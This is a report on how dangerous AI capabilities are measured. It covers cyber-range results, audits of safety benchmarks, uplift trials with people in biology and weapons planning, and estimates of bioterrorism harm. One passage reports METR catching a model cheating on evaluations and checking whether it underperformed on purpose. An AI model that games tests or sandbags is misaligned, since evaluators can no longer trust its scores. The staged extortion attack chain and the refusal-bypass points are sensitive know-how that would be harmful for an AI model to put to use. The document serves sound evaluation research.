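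The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had to gain control of the research systems, and AISI gave them that objective and nothing else. They worked out new techniques as they went, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, goes through the caveats in AISI's technical report, and several of them made the task easier than a real attack:

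- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to anything it noticed.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

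The router error let the models skip part of first access, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. Other differences between the range and a real network could make the real step easier or harder than the test. The range had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and no real users or neglected old systems, which often give attackers an opening. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

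How much the missing security team matters depends on the threat model. The extortion group picks companies with few people to answer alarms, and at three in the morning such a company may be about as well watched as Zero Energy was. The test is much less like an attack on a bank with staff on duty all night. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly by attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a small simulated network doesn't closely resemble either. But a model can also meet the definition by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, and Zero Energy resembles that quite closely. A test's fidelity therefore has to be judged against a particular threat model. AISI's earlier ranges were less like most targets, since AISI acknowledged that they lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

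The conditions in persuasion tests also differ from real ones. Anthropic tested a model's influence on simulated people and called the result inconclusive, which seems right. A simulated person has no money to lose, no lawyer to call and no memory of fraud training. It may give way more easily than a real person or hold out longer, and nobody knows which without a comparison against real people. A developer could fill the empty row for extortion and payment with a simulated negotiation, but this would hardly reduce the uncertainty until someone had compared the simulated victims with real ones.

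### What audits of safety benchmarks found

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how well AI benchmarks work. Most of the benchmarks they examined measure how models behave, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, rather than dangerous capability, but the same checks would work on both.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

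F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark labels 52.7% of its records unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models that produced usable answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Another model, o3-mini, correctly identified 97% of the safe records but had an F1 of 0.702, barely higher than the program's. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

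Wang and colleagues also compared how three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge. The two benchmarks target different behaviour, so this doesn't make either invalid, but a developer can't use one score in place of the other. AgentHarm's rankings did agree with those from a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is decent evidence that the two tests measure something related (convergent validity), though the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Whether R-Judge measures something distinct from general knowledge (discriminant validity) depended on the scoring.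 Its F1 score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records recognised correlated at only 0.16.

They also nearly reported a spurious correlation. Across seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm seemed worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Developers often compare a new model with a handful of its predecessors, so they could be misled in the same way.

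In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that scoring mattered at least as much as the prompts. They took five benchmarks that test for harmful answers, separated each one's prompts from its scoring method, and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer graded the same answers. One benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call this suggestive because the sample was small.

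The study then checked whether different benchmarks' scores for the same type of harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's scores for different types of harm. They did in only four of ten categories. Agreement was better for concrete harms such as fraud than for privacy, hate or political campaigning, where people also disagree about what counts as harm. Steps in an attack are mostly concrete in this sense, so the result is mildly encouraging for cyber tests and less so for tests of manipulation.

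Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether a single score measures a single tendency to refuse. They examined HELM Safety, a public suite of benchmarks. Of its four datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests, three barely distinguished between AI models, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. On the fourth, HarmBench, they fitted statistical models to the results of 81 AI models on 398 items. A statistical model with one dimension, which assumes a single underlying tendency to refuse, predicted held-out answers clearly worse than one with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. An average across these three kinds of request therefore doesn't isolate any one tendency.

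These problems are common enough that a developer should expect them in its own tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and that only 34% included a statement of which risks they left out. Some of the checks take little effort and don't require running the model again. An evaluator can score a program that always gives the same answer, have a second grader mark the same responses, and compare the test's ranking of models with one from a test of general knowledge.

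### How saturation, refusals and elicitation change a score

Even a well-designed test can become saturated as models improve, meaning that it no longer separates the models researchers want to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that this can happen while scores are still well below full marks. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly or very highly saturated.

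METR's time horizons show how saturation makes an estimate less certain. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributed the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The top of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate and the bottom is less than half of it, so most of the uncertainty is on the high side, which is the side that matters for risk. A saturated test still supports the claim that a model is at least this capable, but it provides very little evidence about how much more the model could do.

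The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR has done. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this rapid improvement in public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of writing them. Another is uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress hardly changed, but a developer deciding whether a model can complete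 a given step needs to know the horizon itself.

Realistic tasks are also harder to score. METR's update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, which no automatic grader could have determined. Evaluators often have to choose between a simplified task that a program can score and a realistic one that needs expensive experts, who may disagree.

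*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined cyber challenges at least once, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. On a set that uses real software and hardware, success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved an "Elite" one. This second set still has headroom to measure progress, and the failures on its Elite challenges suggest where the models' current limits are.

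Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Sivakumar and colleagues gave refused and badly formatted answers a score of zero, which is reasonable for comparing research assistants but misleading for estimating danger, because an attacker may find a way past the refusal. If a model refuses 20% of a test's questions and gets 60% of the rest right, this scoring gives it 48%. Wang and colleagues dealt with unusable answers on one benchmark by counting them all one way and then all the other way, which also works here. The model's true score is 48% if it would have got every refused question wrong and 68% if it would have got them all right. An evaluator should report that range or, better, rerun the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

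Weak elicitation also lowers scores, and evaluators can estimate the effect by varying the effort. On The Last Ones, an earlier range with 32 steps, AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the amount of text it could process and produce. If the curve is still rising when that budget runs out, the score reflects the budget as much as the model. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in three of ten attempts. With a 30% chance of success each time, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A real network might not allow five attempts, because the first failure could alert the defenders, so the right number to report depends on the step.

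More attempts help less when the attacker can't tell which one worked. Sivakumar and colleagues found that taking the best of ten answers raised scores considerably, but a grader picked the best answer using the rubric, which a novice wouldn't have. In a cyberattack, the attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, because it either gains access to the machine or doesn't.

Models can also distort a score deliberately. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review also caught the model cheating in many cases. Undetected cheating raises a score and underperformance lowers it, so someone has to read at least a sample of the transcripts before trusting the score.

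### Grading the extortion case

A simple scale can record all this beside each step. In this illustrative version, which is not an established standard, a step gets 0 if it has no test, 1 if the test consists of knowledge questions, 2 if the model performs a simplified version of the task, and 3 if it performs the task under near-real conditions.

In the extortion case, suppose the victim-research test consists of questions about invented company profiles that the testers supply. But the flawed servers run real commercial software behind the usual protections, with flaws that small companies often leave unpatched.

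| Step | Grade | Main mismatch | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 1 | The model never has to find a company itself | Too high |
| 2. First access | 3 | Covers software flaws only, not bought passwords or tricked employees | Small for this route |
| 3. Movement through the network | 2 | Small network with no security staff | Too high |
| 4. Avoiding active defenders | 0 | No test | Unknown |
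| 5. Theft or encryption of data | 2 | Testers have marked the files that matter | Too high |
| 6. Extortion and payment | 0 | No test | Unknown |

The last column records the direction in which a test differs from the real step, because the grade shows only how far apart they are. The practice network in step 3 is easier than a real one, so a failure there is stronger evidence than a pass. Saturation and poor elicitation also belong in this column, since a near-real test with a tiny budget can still produce a score that is far too low.

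The average of the grades, 1.33 out of 3, is meaningless, first because the grades only put tests in order. The distance from no test to knowledge questions may not equal the distance from a simplified task to a near-real one. Yu and colleagues raise the same problem with scales for the severity of harm, where it is often unclear whether neighbouring levels are equally far apart. The choice of numbers can also reverse a comparison. A second developer with grades of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 has a higher average, 1.5. But if the four levels were numbered 0, 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the same order, the first developer would have the higher average, 3 against 2.5.

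An average also lets a good test of one step make up for a missing test of another, but in the attack, success at one step doesn't make up for failure at another. If the developer replaced the reconnaissance questions with a near-real exercise, the average would rise from 1.33 to 1.67, but nobody would know any more about whether the model can hide from a security team. The developer should publish the whole row of grades (1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 0), with the result of each test and the reason for each grade. Two people should assign the grades separately. If they disagree, the description of the real step may be too vague to compare with a test, in which case they should clarify it before debating the grade.

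## Checking test scores against trials with people

Most of the tests graded so far measure what a model can do alone, but the extortion group consists of people, who might misunderstand good advice, never ask for it, or catch a mistake that the model missed. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. An uplift trial measures this by comparing two groups of people, only one of which gets the model.

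### How an uplift trial works

Suppose the developer wants to measure uplift on first access. It recruits 100 people with the skills its threat model describes, such as a year or two of programming, and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. The control group gets a search engine and free hacking tools. The other group also gets the model, with its safeguards switched off. Everyone has two weeks to break into the same practice company, and graders who don't know who had the model decide who succeeded.

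Random assignment prevents the most motivated people from all choosing the group that uses the model. Blinded scoring prevents graders who expect the model to help from marking its users too generously. Blinding matters most when the task is to write a plan, and less when the result is clear-cut, such as whether someone got into a network. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as people do with it, those people were probably just passing on its answers.

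The developer then has to choose whether to report the result as the ratio of the two success rates, the difference between them, or the odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. These invented results show how much the three measures can differ.

| Step | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
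|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 points | 3.1 |
| Breaking in through a software flaw | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 20 points | 3.9 |
| Researching victims | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.3 |

The model triples the success rate on each of the first two steps. But if 100 groups attempt each step, the model adds two successes on the first and 20 on the second. The ratio is convenient for multiplying steps together, and Vaccaro and colleagues prefer it because it allows comparisons between tasks with different units. The difference shows how many more attackers would succeed. A developer should publish the success rates both with and without the model so that readers can calculate either measure.

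A ratio also has no finite value when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the calculation then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, a single success can make the ratio infinite, as when none of ten people succeed without the model and one of ten succeeds with it. Yet even if the true success rate without the model were 25%, there would be a more than 5% chance that nobody in a group of ten succeeded.

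### A computer study and a laboratory trial

Two February 2026 studies gave biology novices AI models from around mid-2025 and got seemingly contradictory results. One found a large improvement on computer-based tasks, and the other found no significant improvement in completing a series of laboratory tasks.

The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered sets of difficult questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer design or coding task each, with or without models. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, above the average for expert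 virologists, while people without models scored 5.1%. The exception was a virology design task for which everyone received the key published paper, so the models had less to add.

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and they label its 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one. They put accuracy at about 5% without models and over 17% with them, so novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate. These accuracies fit an odds ratio of 4.16. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, accuracy with models would be about 21%. The odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of accuracies here only because both accuracies are low. On one coding task, where scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, the ratio of scores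 is 4.7 and the odds ratio is 17.5.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Practised users might therefore have got much more out of the same models.

For the much longer laboratory trial, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. An independent statistician assigned them to two groups. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory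 methods. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the staff assessing them couldn't tell which group they came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

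The model group appeared to make more partial progress. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but the results for these steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has completed the earlier ones.

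Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance of any improvement. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. These are reasonable best guesses, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

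| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Outcome | Accuracy of answers and designs | Completing three core tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Main effect | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | None | Ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

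Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 gives a factor of 2.9, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much computer-based results overstate laboratory uplift, or a sound basis for a developer with only such results to discount its own scores. The first number is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. Using 3.5 instead of 4.16 would remove this mismatch, but the two studies also had different participants, tasks and amounts of time, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from moving into a laboratory. Even without these problems, combining the two studies' intervals would give a factor anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.5.

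There is also no reason to expect the factor to be constant across models. A model that gives mostly wrong laboratory advice might double people's quiz scores without helping them in the laboratory, while its successor might improve both. It would be better to have the same kinds of people do both quizzes and laboratory tasks with several models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using such data to predict uplift from benchmark scores, with new human trials as spot checks. That would take many trials, and this is the only large one in a laboratory.

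### What the laboratory trial could have detected

A trial that finds no significant effect rules out only the effects it was large enough to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Outside experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12% and 27%. Because the true rate was nearer 6%, each group had only a handful of successes to compare.

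Five people in the control group succeeded. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That is 17% of the group, or 2.6 times the control group's rate.

The true effect would have to be larger still for the trial to detect it reliably. For 80% power with a one-sided 5% test, the true success rates p₁ (without models) and p₂ (with them) have to differ by roughly

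p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where n is the number of people per group and the two constants come from the normal distribution. If p₁ is 6.6% and n is 76, the equation holds when p₂ is about 20%, because the right-hand side is then 2.487 × 0.054, or 0.134. For control rates between 5% and 7%, p₂ has to be between about 17.5% and 21%. The trial could therefore reliably detect a tripling or more of the success rate, but it could easily have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues' own calculations agree, with 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people per group.

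The interval around the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models more than doubling people's success rate or making them much less likely to succeed, but fit poorly with a tripling.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a null result with an equivalence test. The developer decides in advance how large an effect would matter, then checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. The laboratory trial would comfortably rule out a fivefold increase, their example of a worrying effect, but not a twofold one. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" should therefore say how much uplift it would consider dangerous and whether its trial could have detected that much. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

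### Two small trials of weapons planning

Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. Anthropic's planning trial had 8 to 10 people per condition, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The scores were 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it, and Anthropic calculated the ratio as 2.53, below its threshold of 2.8.

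Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's trials among those with problems such as inadequate samples, and a fixed threshold makes a small sample more of a problem. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8. The group was so small that one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have been enough. Opus 4's result was too close to the threshold for the trial to show which side it was on, so Anthropic's decision to apply the stronger safeguards anyway looks sensible.

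A threshold set as a ratio also depends on who is in the control group. Nobody can score more than 100%, so once the control group scores above about 36%, no model can reach a ratio of 2.8. Recruiting more skilled participants could therefore make the same model look safer. The ratio also compares rubric scores rather than chances of success. Every plan in the trial contained critical errors, so a plan with two and a half times the score might be no more likely to work.

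The AI developer Reflection ran a similar trial for Beam, its first model with openly published weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without scientific backgrounds spent five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

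Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that the difference wasn't statistically significant, that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and that the trial covered only one pathogen. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because it had no group without AI. The very low scores suggest only that neither model could get most complete beginners far in five hours.

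Comparing Beam with an existing open model is a sensible way to study marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. However, the comparison may reflect differences in refusals as well as ability. On a separate benchmark of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Anyone who downloads Beam can retrain it to refuse less, so a trial of an open-weight model should include a version without refusals, as Anthropic's trial of a closed model did.

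### A framework for calling uplift material

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed rules for deciding when uplift is large enough to matter. They call the rules "threshold exceedance criteria" and tried them out on an unreleased model, with 527 participants.

1. **Choose the participants.** They should have some relevant training, but not much. For biology, this meant at least one relevant college-level course but no completed degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues reason that people with no training couldn't act on the advice, and that experts don't need it.
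2. **Set the scope.** Each participant plans an attack in a fixed scenario, with a given attacker, budget and target, and covers a list of stages from acquiring materials to carrying out the attack. The scenarios aim at 100 or more casualties, except the nuclear one, which is about acquiring and smuggling material.
3. **Divide people into three groups.** Group A plans for a day with only the internet, then revises the plan on a second day with the model. Group B plans with only the internet, and group C has the model from the start.
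4. **Grade the plans.** At least two technical and two operational experts score each plan without knowing whether the planner had the model. A further expert joins when their scores differ too much.
5. **Test for material uplift.** Comparing group C with the first-day plans of groups A and B gives "generative" uplift, the help with writing a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's two days gives "revisionist" uplift, the help with improving an existing plan. Uplift is material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons are statistically significant and show an improvement of at least 10% of the scale.
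6. **Apply three further criteria.** Experts must rate at least 10% of the sampled advice as expert-level. The model must have given technical instructions for more than 70% of the plans. And the plans' estimated chances of success must exceed a threshold based on past plots.

The framework counts a model as providing uplift only if it meets every criterion. The model gave technical instructions for at least 96% of the plans in every domain, but the other results varied:

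| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level advice | Chance of delivery (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met all the criteria. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at that domain, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Gupta and colleagues retested it. Expert-level advice was common even where the model made no material difference to people's plans, so a developer that measured only the quality of the advice would have flagged a risk in all four domains.

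The radiological result is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. The rule requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but Gupta and colleagues mention only significant generative uplift in explaining the finding. The two kinds of uplift also need separate treatment because revisionist uplift is less well controlled. Nobody revised a plan on a second day without the model, so group A's improvement combines the model's help with the effect of four more hours and a fresh look. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would separate these effects.

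The thresholds based on past plots are also fragile. The 7% for radiological delivery comes from three of 42 cases. No biological or radiological plot on record caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used smaller attacks to set the mass-casualty thresholds for those two categories. The experts gave the chemical plans the same 11% chance of delivery and of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every successful release would harm at least 100 people. In the database behind the thresholds, only 11 of 214 chemical releases (about 5%) harmed that many. Part of this gap may arise because the scenarios aimed at mass casualties and many real plots didn't, but the gap is still a reason to trust the comparison between groups more than the absolute percentages.

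Researchers disagree about whether it is more important to avoid false alarms or missed risks. To keep false alarms rare, Gupta and colleagues require two comparisons to agree and use the Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each measure when a study tests many. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks and want uncorrected results published as well. For catastrophic harms, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a false alarm leads to more testing or an unnecessary filter, and publishing both sets of results takes little extra work.

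### Reasons a trial may understate or overstate uplift

The laboratory trial gave novices about 156 hours, with no studying at home, while a determined attacker might spend a year. Many participants also made limited use of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though images can help when an experiment goes wrong. The participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, which weakens the argument that limited use held the group back, but they may not have used the models well. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, adds that other people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

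The trial's models were also worse than current ones, and bad advice explains part of the result. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This suggested a lack of hands-on skill.

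According to the notebooks, many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, which left only 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. If the other 31 had used the right materials and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been more able in general. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do for novices.

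Researchers disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial supports them on one point, since 55% of the control group managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they had everything they needed.

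The main reason to think the trial overstates the danger is that it supplied the equipment. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or avoid suspicion. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join them into one continuous process. The effect of supplying a laboratory on the uplift estimate depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. If only one attacker in ten could get a suitable laboratory, with or without a model, the chance of success would fall tenfold in both groups, and so would the difference between them, but the ratio would stay the same. If a model also helped people get the laboratory, the trial's ratio would be too low.

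Forecasters seem to make this kind of allowance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

The choice of participants could matter more than any of this, because a small uplift for novices does not imply a small uplift for experts. Novices were the right people for Active Site's question, but a trained biologist can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and may need help with only one or two steps. METR calls for pilot studies with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

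No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published so far. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running trials for more capable models. The time a trial takes is a serious obstacle. METR reports that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

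METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model in between. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows more uplift than expected. It can't do that once it has published the weights, so for a model like Beam, a trial needs to finish before release.

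## Turning evaluation results into an estimate of harm

A trial can measure how many more people complete a task with a model's help, but not how many people would want to do harm, how many of them the police would stop, or how much damage the rest would do. To judge whether a given amount of uplift matters, a developer has to combine it with estimates of those other factors, most of which have little to do with AI. Researchers have published calculations of this kind for bioterrorism and cyberattacks, in enough detail for readers to check.

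### Six factors in a bioterrorism estimate

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) estimates how much a hypothetical trial result would change the risk that a "lone wolf" deliberately starts an epidemic. Here, a lone wolf is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the biological risk.

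Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors, A × L × O × R × E × D. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

| Factor | Meaning | Estimate without AI help (PhDs; STEM graduates; others) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with the education and enough money for equipment | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | High |
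| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Low |
| O: operational success | Share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as screening and the police | 67%; 33%; 33% | Medium |
| R: radicalisation | People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Low |
| E: escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% for all | Low |
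| D: damage | Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million for all | High, from natural pandemics |

The evidence is weakest for radicalisation. For STEM graduates, historical cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while some answers to a survey of experts and forecasters implied 100 per million. Righetti thought the highest answers unreasonable and settled on 0.03 per million, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3.

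The main scenario assumes two test results. In a trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. In a separate test, a panel of judges scores attack plans that STEM graduates made with AI at an average of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate forecasting, then gave their own estimates. This table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. None of the figures accounts for safeguards.

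| | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance, with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

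Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people identify viruses more likely to cause an epidemic, the estimates would rise to 1.3% and 52,000 deaths.

The reviewers' medians are close to the author's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing the author's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers also disagreed a lot with each other. On several factors, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's. A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence, since its participants hadn't seen these estimates. On the closest comparable question, their median rose from 0.3% to about 2%, although they also counted epidemics from laboratory accidents.

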